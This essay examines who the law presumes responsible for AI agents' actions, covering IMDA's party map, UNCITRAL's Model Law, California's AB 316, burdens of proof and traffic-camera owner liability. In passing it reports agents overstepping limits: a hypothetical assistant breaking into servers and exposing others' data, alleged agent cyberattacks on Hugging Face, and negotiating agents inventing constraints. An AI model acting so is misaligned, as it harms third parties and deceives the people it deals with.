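# Who Should Be Presumed Responsible for What an AI Agent Does

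## The people behind a software agent, and what attribution means

A software agent is an AI system that takes actions online or in commerce without a person approving each one. People and businesses use them to shop, book travel, negotiate terms, publish text and operate other computer systems. When an agent's action costs somebody money or breaks a rule, the injured party or the authorities need to hold a person responsible, since software has no money to pay damages and no licence to revoke. In law, attribution means treating an agent's action as the action of a particular person.

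Attribution is often hard to establish. A shop may know only that some program placed an order, and a company may know only that some program got into its server. Several businesses and at least one individual usually contributed to what the program did, and they hold most of the records. One proposed answer is a rebuttable presumption. Once the claimant proves one fact (the agent ran on your account), the court accepts another (the agent acted for you) unless you disprove it. People disagree about whether the presumption should apply to the business that runs the agent, the person who gave it the task, or the company that trained the underlying model.

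In a hypothetical purchase, Ana wants 4 chairs for her kitchen and types the request into a shopping agent. Firm B runs the agent as a service, using a language model that firm C trained. The agent orders 40 chairs from shop D. D ships all 40, and Ana refuses to pay for 36.

### Who is involved

More parties are involved in that order than Ana would guess. In spring 2026, Singapore's communications and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), convened more than 20 lawyers from government, universities and industry to map them. The table adapts the map in IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) to the chair order.

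| Role | What this party controls | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, model design, safety tests, limits built into the model | Firm C |
| Tool and framework providers | The browser controls, payment interfaces and building kits through which the agent acts, and who may use them | B's suppliers |
| Deployer | The choice of model and tools, standing instructions, spending limits, the points at which the agent must ask for approval | Firm B |
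| User | The task, its wording, any extra limits, how closely to watch | Ana |
| Third party | Very little in the agent; only its own website and checks | Shop D |

Lawyers also use the word principal for the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Ana is buying for herself, so she is both user and principal. If she were furnishing her employer's canteen, the employer would be the principal and Ana would be only the user.

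The labels vary between documents, and a statute that places a duty on "the deployer" will bind different people depending on how it defines the term. IMDA would call firm B a "system provider" and reserves "deployer" for an enterprise that uses an agent for its own purposes. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. In plainer usage, the deployer is whoever sets the agent up and runs it.

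A deployer and a user can be hard to tell apart. The IMDA group considered a hypothetical in which Alice asks a personal assistant, supplied by a company, to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are stored with a cloud provider whose service is down. Alice has told the agent to check with her before any sensitive step, but she is asleep, and the agent breaks into the provider's servers to get the details, exposing other customers' documents. The group discussed whether Alice was a deployer as well as a user, since she had set the agent's goals and limits. The general view was that she should be treated only as a user.

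The answer changes if Ana runs the agent herself. IMDA mentions OpenClaw, an assistant that gets broad access to its owner's device by default. If Ana installed something like it on her laptop, connected it to C's model and gave it her card number, there would be no firm B. She would be both deployer and user, and she would control every setting that B controls in the table, whether or not she understood it.

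A laboratory that tests its own model is developer, deployer and user at once. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit that the State of California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. A laboratory running its own test has no outside customer to blame, so the argument soon shifts from whose action it was to whether the laboratory took enough care.

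### Four questions about one order

Ana, B, C and D could quarrel for months without noticing that they are disputing four different things.

D first wants to know which agent placed the order and who is behind it, a step called identification. The order might have come from B's shopping agent, another bot, or a thief with Ana's card number. Server logs and account records help, and so would an agent credential, which is a signed record linking the agent to a person.

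Suppose the logs are perfect, and D knows for certain that B's agent placed the order after a request from Ana. D still does not know whether the law treats the order as Ana's or B's. This is the question of attribution, and more logs will not settle it because the answer depends on a legal rule.

Fault is also a separate question. Ana may have typed 40. B may have failed to build in a confirmation step for unusually large orders, or C may have known that its model misread quantities and kept quiet about it. D's page may have sold chairs in packs of ten, and the agent ordered "4" as Ana had asked. The blame falls in a different place in each case, but the same agent sent the same order to the same shop.

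The next question is liability, or who has to pay. The person who pays need not be at fault. Ana might owe D the price of 40 chairs and then recover the money from B, whose software failed her. Lawyers call that recovery recourse. Attribution also doesn't always mean having to pay. The order could count as Ana's and still cost her nothing if consumer law lets her return the chairs.

Engineers have made the most progress on identification, which can be mistaken for progress on the rest. Blycha and colleagues point out that the protocols through which agents now connect to tools and to each other can establish that an agent exists and that someone authorised it in the technical sense, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether the authority behind it was valid. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and list what a court would need to know about each act: the person for whom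 the agent acts, that person's authority and legal capacity, the rights and duties that result, whether anyone can enforce them, and who is liable for any loss. They also argue for a registry of their own design, but one can accept their diagnosis without it, since even a perfect record of who started an agent would not determine the legal consequences.

An AI agent can cause harm even when nobody was careless. The IMDA group went through the precautions open to each party in Alice's case and accepted that all of them might have taken reasonable care and the break-in could still have happened. The cloud provider would then know which agent did the damage and could argue about whose action it was, but a claim that depends on proving carelessness would fail.

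### Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting provides exact wording on attribution for contracts. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a draft statute that binds nobody until a state enacts it. This one covers any computer system that can act without human review or intervention, including systems whose output varies from one run to the next, so it covers agents built on language models.

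Article 7 has four paragraphs:

1. Between the parties to a contract, a procedure that they have agreed for attributing the system's actions comes first.
2. Without such a procedure, the action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. Attribution "shall not be denied on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".
4. Other rules of law continue to govern what follows legally from attributing an action to someone.

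The agreed procedure may be in a contract between two regular trading partners, or in the rules of an online platform that both sides have accepted. It can govern the order that creates a contract as well as later dealings under it.

The fallback in paragraph 2 turns on the word "uses", which the article does not define. UNCITRAL explains in the guide that the aim is to find the person with the "strongest link" to the action, judged objectively and in light of all the circumstances. Five factors may be relevant:

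- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating settings and the action itself;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usage, and the practice that the parties have established between them.

The list is open-ended, and UNCITRAL does not rank the factors. The person need not have known what the system was doing at each step, and a court need not work out what that person had in mind.

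UNCITRAL defines attribution narrowly, as connecting an output to a person rather than to the machine. It distinguishes this from authentication, which checks that a message really came from the person associated with the system. It also distinguishes attribution from liability, although it accepts that courts will ordinarily attribute an action before they apply liability rules to it. An older UNCITRAL text, the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, went further and sometimes allowed the recipient of a message to treat it as the named sender's even after proof that someone unauthorised had sent it. In practice, this put part of the risk of impersonation on the named sender. Article 7 has no such rule. If a thief had sent B's agent shopping on Ana's account, the natural reading is that the thief "used" the system, which is correct but does little to help D.

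Paragraph 3 matters most for agents, because their users so often say that they never expected the result. IMDA discusses a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a cryptocurrency exchange failed to update some security credentials and trading programs then made sales at about 250 times the market rate. The party that wanted to undo the trades relied on the law of mistake, and lost. The majority looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software knew when he wrote it, and found that he did not know of any mistake. The unexpected price was relevant to whether the trades should stand, but not to whose trades they were. UNCITRAL also separates these questions, leaving relief for unexpected results to the law of mistake and similar doctrines, or to an optional article 8.

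### Whose order were the 40 chairs?

Suppose Ana has an account with D and, under the account's terms, any order sent through it counts as hers, whether she or a program sent it. Those terms are an agreed procedure, so between Ana and D, the order for 40 chairs is Ana's unless consumer protection law overrides them. The Model Law applies to consumer purchases but does not override consumer protection law. A clause in B's terms of service making users responsible for whatever the agent does would not have the same effect, because D never agreed to it.

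Now suppose the agent checked out as a guest, so there is no account and no procedure to apply. The court has to ask who used the system to place the order, and the factors point to different people. B set the agent up, though Ana arguably deployed it for this order. Control is split, since B chose the model, the standing instructions and whether a large order would trigger a question to the customer, while Ana chose the goods and the number. Ana gets chairs and B gets a fee, but neither gains from chairs 5 to 40. Kitchen furniture shipped to Ana's address looks like Ana's purchase. Trade usage adds little while agents are new, unless B and D have a history, such as B always paying D's invoices and handling returns itself.

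On balance, the guide supports treating Ana as the buyer and B as a service provider, which means her complaint about the surplus chairs is against B. UNCITRAL had in mind contracting parties who use systems that somebody else operates and that they can barely control, and it left intact any claim they have against the system's provider.

But the text also allows a court to attribute the order to B. Deployment is one of the listed factors, and UNCITRAL notes that the person to whom a court attributes an action may be using the system on behalf of someone else. A court could therefore find that B used the system to carry out Ana's request. The ordinary law of agency would then decide whether B had authority to commit Ana to 40 chairs when she had asked for 4. The case for attributing the order to B is stronger the more B does on its own account, such as choosing the shop, holding the money,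 or buying in its own name and reselling. Whether D has a claim against Ana or against B matters a good deal if one of them is insolvent, abroad, or less likely to respond.

Article 7 has two further limits that matter for any presumption. It has no rule on who must prove how the system was used, or on what happens when nobody can, and it applies only to contracts. UNCITRAL suggests that the article's concepts may offer guidance elsewhere, but the strangers whose documents leaked in Alice's case have no contract for it to apply to.

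### The agent as an instrument

Every reading of the chairs example so far holds a human being or a company responsible, never the agent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains why by separating three layers that arguments about AI often conflate. Status is whether something is a legal person, with rights and standing of its own. Attribution is how the law assigns intent and responsibility for conduct. Governance covers managing risk and compensating harm through liability regimes, regulation and insurance. A legislature can change the governance of shopping agents, for example by requiring B to carry insurance, without deciding anything about their status.

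An obvious objection to attribution is that if courts treat what an agent does as intentional and legally significant, they seem to be treating it as a person in all but name. Gervais and Nay reply that attribution works one doctrine at a time, so conduct may count as intentional in a tort case and not in a criminal one, whereas personhood brings many consequences at once. They also describe the AI as "the means of attribution, not its target", since attribution gives the software no rights and leaves responsibility with the human or corporate principal.

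Most legal systems already take this approach. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology, took the same view of English law in July 2026. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the Taskforce defines AI as autonomous technology that has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer. California has written part of this approach into statute. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a civil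 claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though defences based on causation, foreseeability and shared fault survive.

The reasons are mostly practical. A court cannot jail or shame a shopping agent, and the agent has no assets to seize, so a judgment against it would have no effect unless it reached the people behind it. Gervais and Nay add that legal personality could let those people shift blame onto the software while keeping control of it. The word "agent" is confusing here because in law an agent is a person with authority to create legal relations between a principal and others. A software agent is not an agent in that sense, even when lawyers apply rules borrowed from agency law to it.

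Gervais and Nay borrow one such rule, under which someone who delegates discretion carries the risk of how the agent uses it. They support it with an experiment in which two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. Every session ended in agreement, and the agents regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. On this evidence, a firm that tells an agent to get the best terms it can should expect it to make some things up while bargaining, and should answer for that. The argument has less force against Ana, because she gave the agent a number and left it no discretion to change it.

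Gervais and Nay also don't say which person should come first. They would divide responsibility according to what each party decides: developers shape the system's behaviour, deployers choose its setting and safeguards, and users decide whether and how to rely on it. In the chairs case, that description fits C, B and Ana, so D, who has 36 chairs to take back, would still have to work out whom to sue.

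## What a legal presumption does

A presumption would spare D part of that work. The claimant proves one fact, which lawyers call the basic fact, and the court then accepts another, called the presumed fact. For example, the basic fact might be that someone mailed a correctly addressed letter, and the presumed fact that it arrived.

Suppose Ana denies asking for chairs. D proves that B's agent placed the order during a session on Ana's account. From that basic fact, the court presumes that Ana gave the agent the task. Ana can challenge the basic fact by showing that B's records confused her account with someone else's, in which case the presumption doesn't arise. Or she can accept the records and show that a thief had taken over the account. Only the second argument rebuts the presumption, and it is often harder to prove because most of the evidence concerns a stranger.

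The presumption only supplies a missing fact about who did what. The court still needs a rule such as article 7 to treat the order as Ana's, and she can still make any argument about mistake or consumer rights.

### Production and persuasion

How much the presumption helps D depends on what Ana must do to rebut it. Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to bring some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the court. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

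American lawyers have argued for more than a century about which burden a presumption should move. The official commentary on Hawaii's evidence rule, *Rule 302 Presumptions in civil proceedings* (1980), sets out the two main views. James Bradley Thayer, writing in 1898, thought a presumption should move only the burden of production. Once Ana brings enough evidence to support a finding in her favour, the presumption disappears, so lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. Edmund Morgan thought many presumptions reflect a social policy that deserves more weight, and wanted them to move the burden of persuasion.

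A "bursting bubble" presumption takes little evidence to rebut. Under Rule 301 of the Idaho Rules of Evidence, Ana needs only evidence that would allow "reasonable minds" to conclude that the presumed fact is false. If she offers none, the court must treat the fact as proved.

Suppose Ana testifies that she never gave the task, and shows an alert about a login from a device she doesn't own. D answers that the chairs went to her address. The jury finds both accounts equally likely. D loses on Thayer's view, because the presumption has disappeared and D had to convince the jury, but Ana loses on Morgan's. The choice between these views doesn't matter if Ana stays silent or has overwhelming proof. It determines the outcome when the evidence is thin, as it often will be in disputes about agents when neither side has the full logs.

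Congress debated the same question before it enacted Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. The advisory committee that drafted the rule sided with Morgan. The House of Representatives preferred a compromise that left the burden of persuasion where it was but let the jury weigh the presumption as evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee objected that a presumption is a way of dealing with evidence, not evidence itself, and noted that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 "troublesome years". The enacted rule shifts only the burden of production.

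The account record can still help D after contrary evidence ends the presumption. If Ana offers no such evidence, a federal judge tells the jury that if it finds the session ran on her account, it may presume she gave the task. If she does offer some, the judge can no longer give that instruction, but may still tell the jury that it can infer from the account record that she gave the task. *Rule 301* of the Indiana Rules of Evidence (2014) goes a little further. It leaves the burden of persuasion with D, but gives the presumption "continuing effect" after contrary evidence comes in.

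The federal rule also applies only by default. A federal statute can override it, and state law governs a presumption's effect on state-law claims, which include most contract and tort disputes in the United States. So a legislature that enacted "the operator is presumed responsible" without specifying the presumption's effect would leave the hardest question to each state's evidence law. Two identical disputes about an agent could come out differently in two states.

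### Rules that resemble a presumption

A conclusive presumption is one that no evidence can rebut, so in practice it works as a rule of liability. A statute that conclusively presumes account holders responsible for every order sent from their accounts makes them liable even for a thief's orders, just as a statute imposing that liability directly would.

A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Under article 7 of the Model Law, for example, an action is attributed to the person who "uses" the system only if the parties have not agreed on a procedure for attribution. Ana can rebut a presumption by proving facts, but she can avoid a default rule only by showing that there was an agreement. Article 8, the optional provision on unexpected actions, is also a default. It prevents D from relying on the order for 40 chairs if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and D knew,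 or should have known, that she didn't expect it. A very large order to a private address might be enough to put D on notice. But UNCITRAL states in its guide that article 8 creates no presumption and allocates no burden of proof, so local law decides who must prove what D should have known.

If deployers were strictly liable for their agents, the cloud provider in Alice's case would not have to show that anyone had been careless, but it would still have to show whose agent broke in. A presumption about who acted would help the provider link the agent to a person, but the provider would still have to prove carelessness, which may be impossible if everyone took reasonable care. A legislature can combine strict liability with such a presumption. It can also presume something other than who acted, as the EU does with defects and causation in product liability.

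A rule that bars a defence takes one argument away from the defendant, but the claimant still has just as much to prove. California, for example, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) put that rule into section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity".

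If the cloud provider sues the company behind Alice's assistant in California, the company can't argue in its defense that the assistant acted on its own. It can still argue that the intruder was a different program, that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, or that the provider had protected its servers poorly. If the provider can't show whose agent broke in, it loses, as it would have before 2026.

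AB 316 also creates no presumption about who acted, so it gives no basis for choosing between defendants. Alice used the assistant, the company set it up and may have modified it, and another business trained the model. The same bar applies to all of them, and each can still blame the others.

The California legislature knew how limited AB 316 was. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for a June hearing, notes that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims, and that no defendant was known to have won with the autonomy defence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, expressed some regret that the bill would not make it easier for injured people to prove their case. Business groups worried that judges might read the bill to exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the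 text in September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis of *AB 316* (2025).

The law firm Baker Botts thinks the statute makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway. That seems right, although a clear rule can save a plaintiff the cost of rebutting a bad argument. The difficult cases will be about foreseeability. A company that argues "nobody could have predicted that our agent would do this" comes close to saying that the agent acted on its own, and courts will have to decide where the permitted argument ends and the barred one begins.

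Courts do not appear to have applied the section yet. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) discusses a federal ruling of 7 May 2026 in New York, but that case concerned the government's use of ChatGPT to sort grants. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, and argues foreseeability directly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that this was "entirely foreseeable" given the flaws in OpenAI's test environment. A presumption about who acted would add little to this suit, because the state has named the laboratory that was running the agents.

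Article 10 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting is a similar rule for contracts. Unless the law provides otherwise, a party that breaks a legal rule can't escape the consequences "on the sole ground that it used an automated system". If D's own sales bot failed to give Ana information that consumer law requires, D could not use the bot as an excuse. UNCITRAL says the article also covers a party that fails to perform its contract. The drafters first considered a stronger rule that would have required a system's operator to make sure the system complied with the law. They dropped it as their attention moved from operators, who may not be parties to the contract, to the contracting parties. Like AB 316, article 10 does not help a court find out whose bot it was.

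The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill that four representatives introduced in February, combines several of these devices. It would make developers strictly liable when an AI system does something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult did it, unless the user or a business that modified the system intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. It also contains a true presumption. If a person who acted as the system did would have had a certain state of mind, such as intent, the court would presume that the system had it too. The jury would have to accept this unless the evidence persuaded it otherwise, as in Morgan's version of a presumption. The developer could not argue that AI systems can't have mental states, but would have a complete defence if it proved that the system met the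 standard of care for humans doing the same job.

Even this bill creates no presumption about who was behind an agent. A claimant would have to prove that a particular developer's system caused the injury. On an ordinary reading, the claimant would also have to show that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system was negligent, even though those people hold the records.

### Why presume anything

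The advisory committee's notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence give "fairness, policy, and probability" as the reasons for creating presumptions. For AI agents, the fairness argument is mainly about access to evidence.

Probability is the least controversial ground for a presumption. If nearly all sessions on an account come from its owner, a court that presumes so will usually be right and will spare both sides the cost of proving it each time. The US Supreme Court has required a rational connection between the fact proved and the fact presumed. In 1910, in a case about a derailment, it upheld a Mississippi statute that treated an injury from a running train as initial evidence of the railway's negligence. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia presumption in a case about a level-crossing collision, because a collision alone did not suggest that anyone in particular had been negligent.

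The committee found the two decisions hard to reconcile, and pointed out that the Georgia rule had also moved the burden of persuasion. It thought that question had been settled for civil cases by a 1959 decision, in which the Court applied a North Dakota rule requiring a life insurer to prove that a death by gunshot was suicide. Criminal cases have tighter limits. But the contrast between the derailment and the collision is still useful. The fact that an agent session ran on B's servers under a customer's login is good evidence of who was responsible, whereas a program giving D the name "B's shopping agent" is very little evidence, since anyone can type a name.

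Access to evidence gives a less clear answer about whom to presume responsible. B has the session logs, the login history and the agent's instructions, while D has an order form, so it seems fair to make B explain what happened. Ana, though, may know hardly more than D. When UNCITRAL considered disclosure rules, its drafters mentioned operation logs and the deployer's identity as useful information, but accepted that the parties to a contract may be unable to get it when an outside provider runs the system. Access to evidence is therefore a reason to presume against B, but little reason to presume against Ana unless she can make B hand over the records.

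The remaining reasons for a presumption are policy reasons, such as a wish to make businesses that profit from agents pay for the harm the agents do. Policy can justify a presumption when the probabilities are less convincing, and it can also favour defendants. SB 813, a California bill pending in June 2025, would have created a rebuttable presumption against liability for harm from AI that a designated private body had certified.

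In 1928 the Supreme Court divided over how far policy can justify a presumption. Kansas had made bank directors personally liable for deposits that they knowingly allowed an insolvent bank to take, and it treated the insolvency as initial evidence that they knew and consented. Justice Holmes, upholding the statute, reasoned that Kansas could have made directors liable in every case and was therefore free to choose a milder rule. Justice Sutherland dissented because Kansas had not enacted the harsher rule, and the presumption had to make sense on its own terms. A legislature could apply Holmes's reasoning to deployers: if it may make them pay for everything their agents do, it may instead make them pay unless they prove impersonation. Sutherland's objection is still good drafting advice. If the real aim is to make deployers pay no matter who was behind the agent, the statute should say so,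 so that nobody wastes money on a rebuttal that was never meant to work.

The reason for a presumption can also determine its strength. The Hawaii Rules of Evidence follow a scheme that Francis Bohlen suggested in 1920. Presumptions that exist only to make trials easier shift the burden of production, and those that carry out a social policy shift the burden of persuasion. When two presumptions conflict, Hawaii applies the one with the stronger policy behind it, or neither if they have equal weight. In the commentary's example, a woman claims a share of a man's estate as his widow and proves that they married, but her opponent proves that she had married someone else a few years earlier. The law presumes both that the later marriage is valid and that the earlier one continued, and the first presumption wins because stronger policy supports it. A state that presumed both that orders belong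 to the account holder and that they belong to the deployer could need a similar rule, unless it was willing to hold Ana and B liable together.

### A thousand disputed actions

A simple calculation with invented figures shows when a presumption reduces mistakes. Suppose claimants trace 1,000 disputed actions to registered operators, each of whom denies involvement. In 900 cases the operator's agent took the action, and in the other 100 someone impersonated it.

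Suppose the registered operator was responsible in 900 of 1,000 cases. If claimants must prove this and can do so in 30% of the 900, they win 270 cases and wrongly lose 630. Now suppose the court instead presumes that the operator was responsible and puts the burden of persuasion on the operator. If innocent operators can rebut the presumption 70% of the time and responsible operators never can, the court wrongly holds 30 of the 100 innocent operators responsible, and the number of mistakes falls from 630 to 30.

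This assumes that courts never accept a false rebuttal. If they accepted one from one in ten of the 900 responsible operators, 90 valid claims would also fail, but the total of 120 mistakes would still be far below 630.

A presumption that moved only the burden of production would probably help claimants less. If half of the 900 responsible operators produced enough evidence to end the presumption, perhaps an employee's statement that the agent was switched off, claimants would have to prove the link in those 450 cases. At a 30% success rate, they would lose 315 of them.

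Now make the registration less reliable, so that 600 of the 1,000 actions are impersonations, and let innocent operators rebut only 20% of the time. Under the ordinary burden, claimants fail in 280 of the 400 true cases. Under the presumption, the court wrongly holds 480 operators responsible. Changing one figure at a time shows which problem does the damage:

| Impersonations per 1,000 | Innocent operators who can rebut | Good claims that fail without the presumption | Innocent operators held responsible with it |
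|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 630 | 30 |
| 100 | 20% | 630 | 80 |
| 600 | 70% | 280 | 180 |
| 600 | 20% | 280 | 480 |

With these figures, the presumption is worse than the ordinary rule only if the basic fact is unreliable enough to implicate many innocent people and those people cannot easily clear themselves.

Let *p* be the share of actions that really are the operator's, *c* the share of true cases that claimants can prove, and *r* the share of innocent operators who can rebut the presumption. The presumption produces fewer mistakes than requiring claimants to prove their case when *p*(1 − *c*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). If *c* is 30% and *r* is 20%, *p* must be above about 53%. If *r* rises to 70%, *p* only has to be above 30%.

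Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad, but they fall on different people. The 630 failed claims leave shops and hacked businesses to bear their own losses, while the 30 wrongful findings make people who had nothing to do with the agent pay for what an impostor did. Someone who thinks making an innocent person pay is worse than leaving a victim uncompensated can give the wrongful findings more weight. In the first case, the presumption is still better unless one wrongful finding counts for more than 21 failed claims. In the last case, it is worse even if the two count equally.

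## Presuming the owner: camera tickets and internet connections

Cities have long used presumptions against car owners. A traffic camera shows which car ran a red light, and a register shows who owns it, but often nothing shows who was driving. D has a similar problem if B's records prove whose account an agent ran on but not who gave it the task. Courts in the United States and Europe have ruled on how far a legislature may let a presumption against the car's owner replace the missing evidence, and copyright courts have faced the same question about shared internet connections.

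### From photograph to fine

St. Louis, Missouri, authorised a fairly typical camera system in 2005. The state's Supreme Court described it in *Tupper v. City of St. Louis*, a 2015 decision reprinted in the Missouri Department of Transportation's *Automated Enforcement Survey* (2018). It worked like this:

1. A camera at the junction recorded cars running the red light.
2. Employees of a private contractor watched the video, picked out possible violations and looked up each number plate in state records to find the owner.
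3. A police officer reviewed the video and decided whether there was probable cause to issue a notice.
4. The city sent the owner a notice with a photograph of the back of the car and a demand for $100.
5. The owner could pay, or return an "affidavit of non-responsibility" that gave a reason or named the driver. An owner who did neither received a summons, and could plead not guilty and ask for a trial.

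The basic facts were that the car had run the light and that the defendant owned it. The presumed fact was that the defendant had been driving. The defendant could answer that he had sold the car before then, or that a thief or a friend had been driving.

Most American traffic camera systems didn't photograph the driver, though a photograph would have removed much of the need to presume the owner responsible. Government Technology reported in 2009 that 25 states used traffic cameras and that only Arizona, California, Oregon and Colorado photographed drivers.

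The notice matters as much as the photograph, because an owner can't rebut a presumption he hasn't heard about. Techdirt's *Judge Voids Tons Of Chicago Traffic Camera Tickets Over Due Process Concerns* describes a ruling that more than a decade of Chicago's camera tickets were void. The city had skipped a second notice that its own code required before it could find an owner liable.

### Three rules and a logbook

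Legislatures have found several ways to reach the owner, and only one of them is a true presumption about who was driving.

| Rule | If someone else was driving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The law presumes that the owner drove | The owner owes nothing if he proves it | St. Louis |
| The owner is liable whoever drove | The owner still pays, with a few exceptions such as theft | Chicago, the Netherlands |
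| The owner must name the driver | The driver faces the charge; an owner who stays silent commits a separate offence | United Kingdom |
| The owner must keep a logbook | Nobody pays for the past offence, but the owner must record future trips | Germany |

Chicago made a car's owner liable for a $90 fine even if someone else, such as the owner's son, was driving. Chief Judge Easterbrook (2009), in *Idris v. City of Chicago, Ill*, explained that owners could defend themselves by showing that the car or its plates had been stolen, or that they had sold the car. They could also raise ordinary traffic defences, such as an obscured signal. If the car was on a long lease, the city fined the lessee instead.

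The Netherlands has a similar rule for minor offences that cause no injury or property damage. If the police could not realistically stop the car and identify the driver, the registered owner pays the fine, even if he promptly names the driver. The European Court of Human Rights' *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004) lists three exceptions: someone used the car against the owner's will and the owner could not have prevented it, a business had hired it out for no more than three months, or the owner had already sold it.

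In the United Kingdom, the police can instead require a vehicle's keeper to say who was driving, normally within 28 days, under section 172 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. Failing to answer is an offence, but a keeper has a defence if he didn't know who was driving and could not have found out "with reasonable diligence". A company must also show that it kept no record of who drove and that this was reasonable. The law firm Hodgkinsons, in *Failure to Provide Driver Information*, gives the current penalty as six points on the keeper's licence.

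German law punishes the driver for speeding and lets the owner refuse to give evidence in some circumstances, so the authorities may be unable to identify the driver. When that happens, section 31a of the vehicle licensing regulations (StVZO) allows them to order the owner to keep a logbook of who drives the car. The order can cover several vehicles, including ones the owner registers later. When an owner plainly refuses to help, Bavarian courts do not require the authorities to make random inquiries with little hope of success. An owner who lawfully stayed silent can still receive an order, because its purpose is road safety, not punishment. In one Bavarian case, the authority chose nine months because the offence was serious, and decided against an unlimited order because it was the first.

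These rules differ most in how they treat an owner who falsely blames someone else. Under the St. Louis rule, an owner who lies convincingly wins the case. Chicago's rule gives the owner no reason to tell that lie, but an honest owner pays the ticket when a friend was driving and then has to get the money back. The British rule still depends on the owner telling the truth, though he has to give the police a name they can check. The German rule lets this driver get away but makes it harder for the next one to do so.

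### The harsher American rule survived

Owners who had paid fines for other people's driving challenged Chicago's ordinance under the US Constitution and lost. A $90 fine did not affect any fundamental right, so the city needed only a rational reason for its rule. Easterbrook thought the reason was obvious, since cameras identify cars more reliably than they identify drivers. If owners could escape fines by blaming friends or children, the city would find it "essentially impossible" to prove them wrong.

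He also thought that fining owners would make them more careful about lending their cars, and that they could often make the driver repay them. He compared the rule to tax penalties. A taxpayer may have to pay for his accountant's mistake, which gives him a reason to choose the accountant carefully, and he can then sue the accountant for malpractice. Some owners can't control how their car is used, like a parent in California whose child drives the family car at college in Chicago. Easterbrook accepted that the rule would fine a few of these owners, since the Constitution doesn't require a traffic ordinance to fit every case.

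St. Louis gave owners more ways to avoid liability than Chicago did, but only the St. Louis ordinance was struck down. The city argued that its presumption shifted only the burden of production. The Missouri court disagreed, because the ordinance let the authorities drop a case if the owner supplied "satisfactory evidence", which the court read as requiring the owner to prove that he had not been driving. That shifted the burden of persuasion to the owner, when prosecutors in a criminal case must carry it on every element of the offence.

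The court had to explain why the criminal rule applied to a traffic ordinance, which is not quite a criminal law. It noted that the city had to prove violations beyond reasonable doubt, that a $100 fine is a lot of money for many people, and that running a red light adds two points to a driver's licence. In an earlier parking case, the same court had upheld strict liability for owners partly because the fine was small and did not affect the owner's licence.

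Justice Holmes would probably have found the two results odd, given his view in the Kansas bank case that a state free to impose strict liability may choose a milder presumption instead. The distinction makes more sense if the objection is to a false accusation. Chicago made owners pay because they owned the car, while St. Louis treated them as having run the light themselves, with the resulting license points, on evidence that did not show who was driving. The two courts also applied different constitutional tests, so *Idris* doesn't show that the St. Louis ordinance would have been upheld in Chicago.

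The Missouri ruling had a large practical effect. When the Missouri Department of Transportation surveyed police agencies more than two years later, only the city of Hannibal reported still having cameras. The ruling still allowed cities to photograph the driver and prove the case in the usual way.

### The European test

The European Court of Human Rights developed a more general test in a customs case, *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport in 1979 to collect a parcel of food from Zaire. He took a padlocked trunk with no name on it, although an airline official had suggested that he leave it alone, and walked through the customs channel for people with nothing to declare. Officers found 10 kg of cannabis under a false bottom. Two days later, a parcel with his name on it turned up in Brussels, containing flour, palm oil and peanut butter.

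The French appeal court acquitted him of importing drugs because it thought he might have made an honest mistake. It still convicted him of smuggling, and he had to pay 100,000 francs, because customs law treated the person in possession of smuggled goods as liable. He could have avoided liability only by proving something like an unavoidable error, which was hard to argue after the official's warning.

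The Strasbourg judges found no violation. They accepted that every legal system uses presumptions, but held that states must keep criminal presumptions "within reasonable limits". Those limits must reflect what is at stake for the accused and leave them a real defence. The French courts had weighed the evidence about the trunk and the warning rather than applying the presumption automatically.

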